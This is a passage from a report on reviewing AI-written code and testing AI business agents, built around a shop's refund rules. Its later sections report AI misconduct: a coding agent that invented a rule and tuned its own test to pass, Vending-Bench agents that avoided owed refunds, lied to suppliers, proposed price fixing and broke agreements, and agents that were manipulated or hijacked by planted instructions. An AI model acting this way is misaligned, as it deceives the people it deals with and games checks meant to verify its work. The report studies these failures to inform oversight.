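An experiment with users shows a similar weakness. Eleven people who had never seen Anota or the programs each annotated six applications, and their annotations caught the known flaw in 55 of 66 cases. But only four of the eleven wrote annotations that caught the one flaw in access control. Catching it required knowing how the application was supposed to authorise requests from other programs, which nothing near the faulty code explained.

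Wang and colleagues say that such a flaw isn't an ideal target for Anota, since a developer who knows that a function needs protection can just protect it. At the shop, someone who thinks of the annotation could write the missing check instead. The objection is fair when the same person writes the rule and the code. It is weaker when a coding agent writes the code and may later rewrite it, because the annotation would still detect a version that lost the check. This works only if the agent can't delete or weaken the annotation.

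### Proofs and specifications

A fuzzer tests only the inputs it tries. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The paper *Intent Formalization* puts its hope in such specifications once people stop reading code. A proof, though, is only as good as the specification, and the shop's $200 limit shows why. The rule could become either of these statements:

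- **Each refund:** no refund of more than $200 goes out without a second approval.
- **Each order:** no refund that takes the order's total above $200 goes out without a second approval.

A verifier could prove that the refund function satisfies the first statement, because the function holds every request above $200. The proof would be correct, but Ana could still collect $600 in three requests. The verifier would find a counterexample to the second statement in an order with $200 already refunded and a new request for $200. Neither result would show which statement the shop meant.

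A specification can also describe the wrong thing. For example, it might require that the recorded refunds on an order never exceed the price. The function satisfies this, but Ana can still use the −$100 refund to collect $700 on a $600 order while the record shows $600. To rule this out, whoever writes the specification has to think, as a reviewer would, to count the money that leaves the shop and describe how the payment system treats negative amounts.

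Language models can help write specifications if they have good ones to imitate. Gao and colleagues describe PropertyGPT, a 2025 system in which a language model uses expert-written properties as a guide to write properties for a smart contract, then passes them to a verifier. They argue that it struggles with unfamiliar kinds of contract, for which no such examples exist. They couldn't compare it with LogicScan because PropertyGPT's software isn't public.

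Generic flaws are easier to confirm than violations of business rules. Blain and Noiseux could use a mathematical solver to confirm flaws in AI-written code because everyone agrees, for example, that a program shouldn't read memory outside its limits. A shop has to write down its refund limit before people can agree on whether code breaks it.

### The cost of a finding

Finding flaws has become cheap compared with checking the findings. Antaeus cost about $27 in model fees for each flaw it found, but it also raised 100 false alarms per flaw. An expert would need about 25 hours to check those at 15 minutes per finding, the assumption used above for AI findings in audits. The free-searching Opus 4.8 agent produced about 60 false alarms per flaw in an average run, which would take 15 hours to check, but it found only four flaws per run, compared with 17 for Antaeus.

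With Anota, people spend the time before testing, on writing annotations. Its makers considered 60 projects and skipped those they couldn't understand within an hour, so finding the 22 new flaws took at most about 60 hours of annotation, or less than three hours each. This leaves out setting up the fuzzer and confirming the results, and the flaws and programs differ from those in the Antaeus test. Still, a gap that large suggests that an hour spent writing rules can save many hours of sorting warnings. The ten professional developers and security analysts whom Wang and colleagues asked all thought an hour per project was reasonable for critical applications, but they also all named the need to learn a new annotation language as an obstacle.

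The same problem occurs outside experiments. According to SRLabs, a flaw in open-source software remains a danger until the maintainers accept the report, merge a fix and release it, and users install the new version. By that measure, Anthropic's 500 validated findings were only a first step. In his post about the unreleased fixes, Joe Malcolm also raised the possibility that the maintainers didn't consider the flaws significant.

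SRLabs also describes a reply by Eli Schwartz about OpenSC, a smart card program that is one of Anthropic's examples. A proposed change to OpenSC replaced a text-copying function, partly because the function triggers static analysis warnings and CVE reports. Schwartz thought the change was an attempt to reduce the number of reports and didn't necessarily mean the maintainers considered the old code unsafe. If he is right, automated findings can take up maintainers' time even on code they believe works.

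Armillotta and colleagues cite larger figures from Project Glasswing, an AI-driven search for vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026 it had produced 23,019 candidates, of which 1,596 had gone to maintainers and 97 had been fixed in the original projects. The rest weren't necessarily false, since many may have been waiting for someone to check or repair them, but that delay is also a drawback of such a search.

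According to SRLabs, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 to receive fewer poor ones. They also tried GitHub's reporting system, then returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in February without bringing back the rewards. GitHub's system hadn't met their needs, which included keeping reports private, tracking the quality of each person's reports, banning people who abused the process, and publishing invalid reports clearly marked as invalid.

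SRLabs requires an input that reproduces the problem, which settles most disputes about generic flaws because anyone can see the stranger's data or the crash. Such an input may not be enough to settle a dispute about a business rule. For example, a tool could prove that the shop pays three refunds of $200 on one order without a second approval, but the engineer who receives the report would still have to ask a manager whether the shop allows it.

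## Records and surveys of how AI-written code is reviewed and maintained

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests there grew by a factor of 3.1, and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5. These figures are close to those of the invented company that began the argument from reviewers' limited time, which tripled its weekly changes while raising its reviewer time by half.

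### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set each engineer a target of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests per month within twelve months. The firm paid for two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and didn't limit their use. It gave He and colleagues its tool logs and repository records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The firm took no part in the analysis.

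The researchers compared each developer with their own past, because the early users of AI were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues and a direct comparison between the two groups would have been misleading. For example, if a developer submitted 20 pull requests a month before she started using AI and 26 afterwards, her output rose by 30%. If colleagues whose use of AI didn't change went from 20 to 22 in the same months, something else, such as pressure from the target, probably raised everyone's output by 10%. The estimated effect of AI is then only the increase from 22 to 26, or about 18%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and this one is staggered because the developers started using AI at different times.

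The method assumes that, without AI, a developer's output would have followed the same trend as her colleagues'. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. But the data can't distinguish the effect of AI from the effect of a developer deciding to work harder in the same month she started using it.

By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter versions gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The unadjusted average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the firm reached its target in the tenth month. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

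### Twice the load for each reviewer

Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The table shows how review changed. The numbers in its last column are rough because they combine the percentages with the growth in volume.

| Pull requests with | Before, per 100 | At the end, share | At the end, for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| a review by a person | 89 | 68% | 211 |
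| a comment written by a human reviewer | 39 | 21% | 65 |
| no review by a person | 11 | 32% | 99 |
| an automated AI review | 19 | 84% | 260 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, roughly in proportion to the growth in their number, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Approvals without any written comment roughly doubled per reviewer. Most of the other additional pull requests were merged without any human review. Since 84% of pull requests had an AI review, at most 16% had no review at all.

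These reviewers approved twice as many changes, and longer ones, without commenting more. Less careful reading probably explains some of this, but reviewers may also approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or because the AI reviewer had already raised the point they would have made.

Within a given month, an author's AI-labelled pull requests were as likely to get a human review as the author's other ones. After adjusting for size, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell for all code, and late in the period the firm began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Changes that did get written comments from a person moved no faster than before. The slowest tenth of them took more than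 about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

These review figures are mostly company-wide before-and-after comparisons. The careful design supports the claim that AI raised output, but it can't separate AI's effect on review from the effect of the firm's decision to automate approvals.

The firm has moved towards having tools read the code while people focus on risk and intent. But the records don't show whether anyone turned the freed attention to business rules. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. At the shop, that would mean listing the files that a person must always review, including the one with the refund function.

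### Reverts and quick fixes

While human review was shrinking at the firm, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If thinner review had let through a lot of broken code, the firm would have had to undo or repair much of it. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors seem simply to have been busier.

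This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Code that crashes or shows customers the wrong price gets noticed within days, so with three times the volume and fewer readers, a serious decline should have shown up in the reverts. It is less reassuring that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times by April 2026, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

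Reverts reveal less about security flaws, because a team reverts only what it notices. When Ana requests a refund on order 10483, the program gives its normal reply, and nobody has a reason to undo the change that made this possible. Such a flaw can stay in the code far longer than the one or two weeks in which the researchers looked for fixes. They also wouldn't have counted a fix made by a security team instead of the original author.

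Security flaws are also too rare to change these figures much. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 pull requests introduce a serious flaw, and that less thorough review doubles this to 4. Even if the firm found and reverted them all, reverts as a share of pull requests would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. If the rate instead stayed at 2 per 1,000, a firm merging 3.1 times as many pull requests would still introduce about 6 serious flaws for every 2 it introduced before.

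### From 61% unreviewed to nearly none

Public repositories seem to give contradictory answers about how often agents' changes go in unread. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of the pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. Two months later, Agarwal and colleagues, whose collection of practitioners' opinions also includes a repository study, reported that the median project merged almost none of its agents' pull requests without human review. (They share two authors with the company study.)

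Most pull requests from agents can go unreviewed even when the typical project reviews all of its own. In a hypothetical set of ten projects, six small ones receive ten pull requests each from agents and review them all, three more receive ten each and review none, and one large project receives 410 and leaves 270 unreviewed. Overall, 300 of the 500 pull requests are unreviewed, or 60%. The average of the ten projects' rates is 37%, and the median is zero. One large project can dominate the pooled figure, which counts every pull request equally, but it hardly affects the median, which describes the typical project. Agarwal and colleagues' data show a similar gap between the average and the median. Over their whole study period, the average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests without human review, although the median was close to zero.

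The choice of projects also affects the figures. Duma and colleagues started with every popular project in the public AIDev dataset that had at least one pull request from an agent. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects where both agents and people had opened pull requests. When Duma and colleagues applied a similar restriction, their figure dropped by more than half.

| Opened by | Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Some review by a person |
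|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agents, projects with both | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| People, projects with both | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In projects with work by both agents and people, people took a recorded part in reviewing agents' work about as often as in reviewing other people's. The paper's text mistakenly gives the share of reviewed cases in which people and AI reviewed together as 40.34%, which overstates human involvement in the first row. The paper's table gives the correct figure, 31% (4,034 of 12,975).

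One product accounts for much of the high figure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) breaks down the same 33,596 pull requests by agent. OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of them (65%), and only 5.4% of those have review records, compared with 51.2% for GitHub's Copilot. Because most of the pull requests came from Codex, the overall figure is of little use for judging how teams that use other agents review their code.

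The dates also differ. The AIDev pull requests come from December 2024 to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues also found a pooled rate above 50% in mid-2025, but by February 2026 it had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for pull requests by people. The 61% is therefore best read as a figure for the first months of coding agents.

The studies define review differently. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, since they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests got only a silent approval from a person. If only written comments had counted as review, the share of pull requests reviewed by people there would have been 39% at the start, instead of 89%.

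### The author as reviewer

Code can receive some human review without a second person looking at it. Agarwal and colleagues grouped merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion and averaged each group's share across projects.

| People in the discussion | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
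| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

For an agent's pull request, "the author" means the developer who gave the agent its task. By that definition, someone independent looked at 25.4% of agents' pull requests and 48.0% of people's. If the agent is counted as the author instead, the developer counts as an independent reader, and the agents' share rises to 65.5%, which is higher than the share for people.

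The payment card standard leaves open whether a developer who instructs an AI agent may approve the code it writes. Under GitHub's approval rule for Copilot, that developer is too involved to approve it. GitHub's approach seems safer for business rules, because a developer who forgot to tell the agent that customers may refund only their own orders is likely to forget it again when reading the result.

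The comments people write in these reviews have also changed. In the projects with both human and agent authors, Duma and colleagues classed 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A reviewer may write such an instruction after reading the code carefully, but may also just be passing on an error reported by an automatic check. The remaining comments don't all reflect careful reading either, since they include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

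Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues report that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without human review, compared with 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged from 8% to 14%. Refactorings look harmless because they are meant to reorganise code without changing what it does, but an agent refactoring a refund function could accidentally remove a check, and changed tests might no longer catch the error.

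Reviewers can cover a larger share of changes while paying less attention to each one. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of changes with no review fell, but they contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time and commented less. A count of reviewed changes wouldn't reveal this pattern. It may be the approval fatigue discussed earlier, and it is consistent with what happened at the company where silent approvals doubled.

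In all of these comparisons, the researchers identify agents by account names, branch names and similar traces, so they count AI-written code as human-written when a developer submits it under their own name. The more common this becomes, the more AI-written code the "human" rows include.

### Review tools in live projects

Qodo, which sells an AI review tool, claims that 80% of pull requests receive no human comment when AI review is switched on. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the figure rose from about 61%, when AI reviewed only a fifth of changes, to 79% at the end of the study. Most pull requests there therefore received no human comment even when AI reviewed few of them.

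*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) quotes Qodo's claim and tests what happens to pull requests when only automated reviewers comment on them. The data again come from AIDev. Of the 281 pull requests with comments only from review bots, 45% were merged, compared with 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. Another 35% of the bot-only group and 22% of the human-only group were closed without being merged.

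The researchers suspected that noisy comments were to blame. For the 98 closed pull requests in the bot-only group, they counted the comments about something important, such as a crash, a security flaw or a design problem. They found candidates by searching for keywords and then checked them by hand. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were about something important. The average share was below 60% for 12 of the 13 bots.

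This doesn't show that noise made people give up on the changes, because the researchers never measured the comments on bot-reviewed changes that were merged. Those comments may have been just as noisy. The difference in merge rates may have a simpler explanation. Maintainers tend to comment on changes they might want, so a pull request that nobody wants ends up with only the bots' comments.

A merge rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure how good the review was. The keyword search could also miss a useful remark about a business rule. For example, "Anyone can refund this order" is the comment a reviewer should make on the refund function, but it contains no obvious keyword.

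How often developers act on review comments is more direct evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from people, but between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. This is consistent with the high share of false positives that SRLabs reported for AI findings in its audits. But developers can also ignore correct comments, and a tool that comments on everything may still point out an important problem. The figures are a reason to ask how often anyone acted on the AI reviews at the company where AI reviewed 84% of changes.

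### Agents and people after the merge

Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, whereas He and colleagues tracked fixes for one or two weeks. The table gives the share of Kraishan's pull requests that were later reverted.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
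| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote the code matters more than whether an agent did. But Codex's low revert rate may reflect less scrutiny rather than better code. The pull requests by people came from 810 projects, which contain only 9,750 pull requests from all the agents together. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests in the table therefore came from other projects, which may have had fewer people to notice a fault. Codex also has the fewest recorded reviews of any agent.

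The measure is imprecise. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and looked for later changes to it whose messages announced a revert. This misses faulty code that someone rewrote without announcing a revert, and it could count the revert of a different change to the same file.

The study also compares agents with people on security, which the benchmarks did not. Kraishan searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests for text patterns that suggest one of eight generic weaknesses, including SQL injection and passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's. Per line of code, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

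A pattern search can't confirm that an attacker could use the flaws it finds, and it has no pattern for a missing ownership check. So the result suggests that agents' code in public projects was no worse than people's for a few familiar generic flaws, but it doesn't cover business rules.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, reached a similar result for bugs in general. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. Agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug as people's, or somewhat less likely. But agents mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may make them look more reliable than they would on harder work, such as payment rules. The two results aren't fully independent, since both studies start from AIDev.

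### What developers say

People who write about code review describe a mechanism that none of the repository studies can detect. Agarwal and colleagues mapped 26 factors and 67 links between them from the 3,100 documents in their sample. Language models labelled passages and attached quotations, and the researchers then worked out the links by hand.

The main causal chain in the map is that AI produces more code, which gives each reviewer more to read, so people read less closely to keep up. One writer says an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review is "skimming, not reading". AI-written code also often looks tidy, which makes reviewers less suspicious. People get to know a program by reading its code, so reviewers who skim become worse at reviewing it later.

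The map marks three links as disputed. Practitioners disagree on whether fully automated review improves or harms code quality, whether it improves or harms security, and whether a strict review policy slows work down. Sending every change to a person lengthens the wait, but sending only risky changes may shorten it. The map is a set of hypotheses to test, and it doesn't measure how strong any link is.

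In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 50.6% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day. In the 2026 edition, which He and colleagues cite, over 70% of developers reported daily use. Part of the increase may come from a change in the question. According to Our World in Data, Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process", but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in a person's role at work. The respondents also aren't a random sample, because frequent users of the Stack Overflow website are more likely to see the survey.

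ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Two thirds complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 87% were concerned about the accuracy of what AI agents produce and 81% about security and privacy. Only 14% used agents daily, so many of the answers about them came from people with little experience of agents.

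Companies that sell code-checking tools have run their own surveys. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* draws on over 1,100 responses and describes a new bottleneck in verifying code, the problem Sonar's products address. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells vulnerability testing, reports in *When AI writes the code, who validates its security?* that 31% of developers lack the time to review AI-generated code before deployment, while 49% have enough. One in five often or always finds vulnerabilities in such code after deployment. The company's summary doesn't give the number of respondents.

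Some of them also told Pentest-Tools.com that the flaws were changing, with fewer obvious mistakes and more "gaps" between what a system does and what the AI assumed it did. This impression supports the case for checking business rules, but it conflicts with tests by Wu and colleagues, in which models did about as badly on SQL injection as on missing ownership checks. Developers may see fewer obvious mistakes because scanners remove them first.

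### Where the answers and the records disagree

Most developers in the survey did not trust AI output, and practitioners say that distrust makes them read more closely. In the company's records, silent approvals by people doubled, and a third of changes got no human review. The survey respondents and the company's staff are different people, but both findings could apply to the same person, since a reviewer who distrusts AI-written code may still have too little time to read it closely.

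The records also give mixed evidence on whether tidy-looking code gets approved faster. Agarwal and colleagues report that in public projects in early 2026, agents' pull requests merged after two to three hours, compared with about eight for people's. At the company, AI-labelled changes spent longer in human review than the same authors' other changes. The company comparison is more careful because it holds the author, the month and the size of the change constant. The public figure may partly reflect easier tasks, or developers merging their own agents' work without waiting for anyone else.

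The gap is widest on security. A fifth of respondents to the Pentest-Tools.com survey often or always find vulnerabilities after deployment, yet reverts at the company stayed flat. The survey measured how often respondents find vulnerabilities, not how many they find per change, and a team that ships three times as much code will find more even if each change is as safe as before. The respondents may also work at firms with weaker checks.

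None of the surveys questioned the people whose pull requests the researchers counted, so nobody knows why reviewers approved some of them without comment. The company could find out about its own approvals by asking its reviewers how many of last month's followed a full reading. It could then plant a few pull requests with a known flaw, as the shop might do with bad refunds, to see how many the reviewers catch.

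## Trials of AI agents that run business tasks

Reading code can't show whether a shop's AI agent follows the refund rules, so someone has to run the agent on many requests and count how often it breaks a rule.

### A test with a simulated customer

Many of these trials use a design that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024). The agent receives a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left it in.

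For the shop, the simulated customer might be told to ask for a full refund on a $600 order and, if the agent mentions the approval rule, to ask for three $200 refunds instead. In the correct final state, one refund would be waiting for a second person's approval and no payments would have been made.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the original test as 115 online retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent must also give the customer any information the task calls for. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that the agent has to refuse in some tasks of τ²-bench, a later version. It has to act in the others, so it can't do well by refusing everyone.

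An agent can reach the correct final state and still break a rule along the way. *CXBench* (2026) scores the procedure separately from the outcome, and gives the example of an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The shop's agent could likewise refund the right amount to the right card without verifying the customer's identity.

The answer key can also be wrong. According to the benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (2026) reports that some remain unsolvable or have no single right answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which ambiguity in a policy is mistaken for an error by the agent. For example, an agent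 tested on the shop's $200 limit could fail for choosing a reasonable interpretation of that limit.

### The same request eight times

An agent may handle a request correctly once and wrongly the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent trials of the same task. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time:

pass^k = *p*^k

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. So if eight customers bring the same complaint, the agent is more likely than not to get at least one wrong. To have a 90% chance of getting all eight right, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on less than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

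A business agent handles far more than eight requests. If the shop's agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 1% wrong, it makes 20 errors a day, or 7,300 a year. If all 20 are undeserved refunds of $60, the shop loses $1,200 a day. The errors may also multiply, because a customer who discovers a request that the agent wrongly grants can repeat it or tell others.

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by giving up or booking the wrong flight. An agent that does break a rule may have misread it, been talked out of it by a customer, followed instructions hidden in data, or put a target ahead of the rule. A remedy for one of these causes may not address the others. For example, clearer wording helps an agent that misread a $200 limit, but not one that ignores the limit to please a customer.

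### Rules that the agent misreads or never finds

Models now do well when the policy is short enough to include in the agent's instructions. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which lists scores reported by the models' makers, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 99.3% on τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks. At that rate, an agent would still get about 14 of 2,000 requests wrong.

Scores are much lower when the agent has to find the rules first. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes banking tasks whose policies are spread over 698 documents. Each task requires information from 18.6 documents on average, and some procedures depend on each other, so the agent must also follow them in the right order.

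| Model | One trial | All four trials | All four, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (later in 2026) | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

The last column is the first figure to the power of four. The measured values are far higher, so each model handles some tasks reliably and fails others almost every time. Companies can therefore give the agent the kinds of request it handles reliably and leave the rest to people, though they have to test the agent to learn which are which.

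The best scores have since risen to about 50%. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent test on the banking tasks, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best score at launch was about 40% even when the agent received the exact documents it needed. Agents also took unrequested actions after doing the right thing, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who needed a replacement card.

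The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tests an earlier step, in which a coding agent builds the business agent. The coding agent received records that a company might keep, including handbooks, support transcripts, spreadsheets and emails. In some of the 53 tasks, it could learn 20 to 25 of the requirements only by questioning a simulated client. The finished business agent then served simulated customers.

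The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5, built business agents that passed 23.9% of the customer tests. An expert working with a model's help built agents that passed 82.2%, but the expert already knew all the rules. Opus 5's agents passed between 48% and 73% of the tests in the airline, retail and telephone tasks, but only 5.9% in banking. Banking accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks, so it largely determines the overall score. It also has 2,969 policy facts, compared with 155 or fewer in each of the others.

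The coding agents searched these records by keyword and read few of them. On the largest banking tasks, each opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They also asked the client at most four questions. When a coding agent asked no questions, the business agent it built scored 16% on average, compared with 50% when the coding agent asked at least four. The difference may partly reflect the tasks, because the coding agents asked only when they noticed a conflict or a gap in the records.

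One coding agent searched three times for a memo that set a minimum funding amount, then finished without it, although the client would have supplied the figure ($2,500) if asked. Another couldn't find a document mentioned in its records, so it made up the rule, included the made-up rule in its own test and adjusted the business agent until the test passed. A coding agent that built the shop's refund agent could do the same with the $200 limit.

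### Customers who talk the agent out of a rule

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service.

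Claudius lost money in the first phase. Employees persuaded it to sell them items, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were entering the vending business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the trial, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the model running the agent, Claudius. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Because Anthropic made many changes together, the trial can't show how much each one helped, but Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective.

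Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Unlike discounts, these cost the shop the full price of an item. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. The shop would face the same risk of shared blind spots if it made a second AI agent the approver for refunds over $200.

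Anthropic attributes the fall in discounts partly to better instructions and partly to employees growing tired of pressing for deals and moving on to other tricks, so the fall doesn't show that Claudius had become much harder to persuade. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. After a proposal to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, an employee, was the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to restore Cash to the job.

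Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to make business decisions the way a kind friend would. A customer of the refund shop could exploit this by writing that a manager has already approved a $350 refund. Even an agent that has been given the approval rule may accept the customer's claim. The shop can prevent this by having a program check the shop's own records for the approval.

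### Hidden instructions and confidential records

Besides customers' messages, a business agent reads text such as suppliers' emails, product reviews and attached invoices. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in such text, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the company. The attack resembles SQL injection, but parameterised queries can't prevent it, because a language model reads the shop's policy and the supplier's email as one stream of text and has to infer which parts to follow.

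Prompt injection can harm people who never dealt with the attacker. An instruction planted in a product review could affect the next customer who asks about that product. The success rate on ordinary τ-bench tasks is weak evidence about this danger, because the simulated customer makes requests openly and the database contains no planted instructions.

The damage a deceived agent can do depends partly on what data it can access. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents in customer-management software and includes requests for confidential information. At the shop, Ana might ask the agent where order 10483 was delivered. The agent can look up the address, and giving it to her would not change the database, so a test that checks only the database's final state would miss the breach.

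Agents score low on newer tests that use business software, but the scores combine different failures. *AutomationBench*, made by the software company Zapier, has agents carry out tasks across several business applications. Claude Opus 5 led it with 26.2% in 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The version that Artificial Analysis runs counts an objective only if the agent completes it without violating a guardrail, so an agent can lose marks by exceeding its authority or by failing to do the work. A company deciding what access to give an agent would need a separate figure for each kind of failure.

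### Targets that compete with rules

In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench*, the agent's goal is to make money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs.

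Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly eight times the Opus 4.6 average.

Some of the money came from customers who were owed refunds. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of the year and noted that it had saved hundreds of dollars. It also told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, although it had ordered from their competitors, and it received a 40% discount.

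Clearer refund rules or resistance to pushy customers would not have prevented this, because the agent had found that refusing refunds raised its balance. The score includes no penalty for unpaid refunds, which in a real business lead to complaints, disputed card payments and perhaps lawsuits. The shop could create the same incentive by asking its agent to keep refunds below 2% of sales. The agent could meet that target by rejecting honest claims for broken lamps without breaking any of the shop's three refund rules, which limit refunds but never require one.

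Newer models don't reliably behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive bargaining of earlier versions, but that Claude Fable 5 resumed it. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. A company that replaces a tested model with its successor therefore can't assume that the test results still apply.

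In a simulated competition in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email each other. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others.

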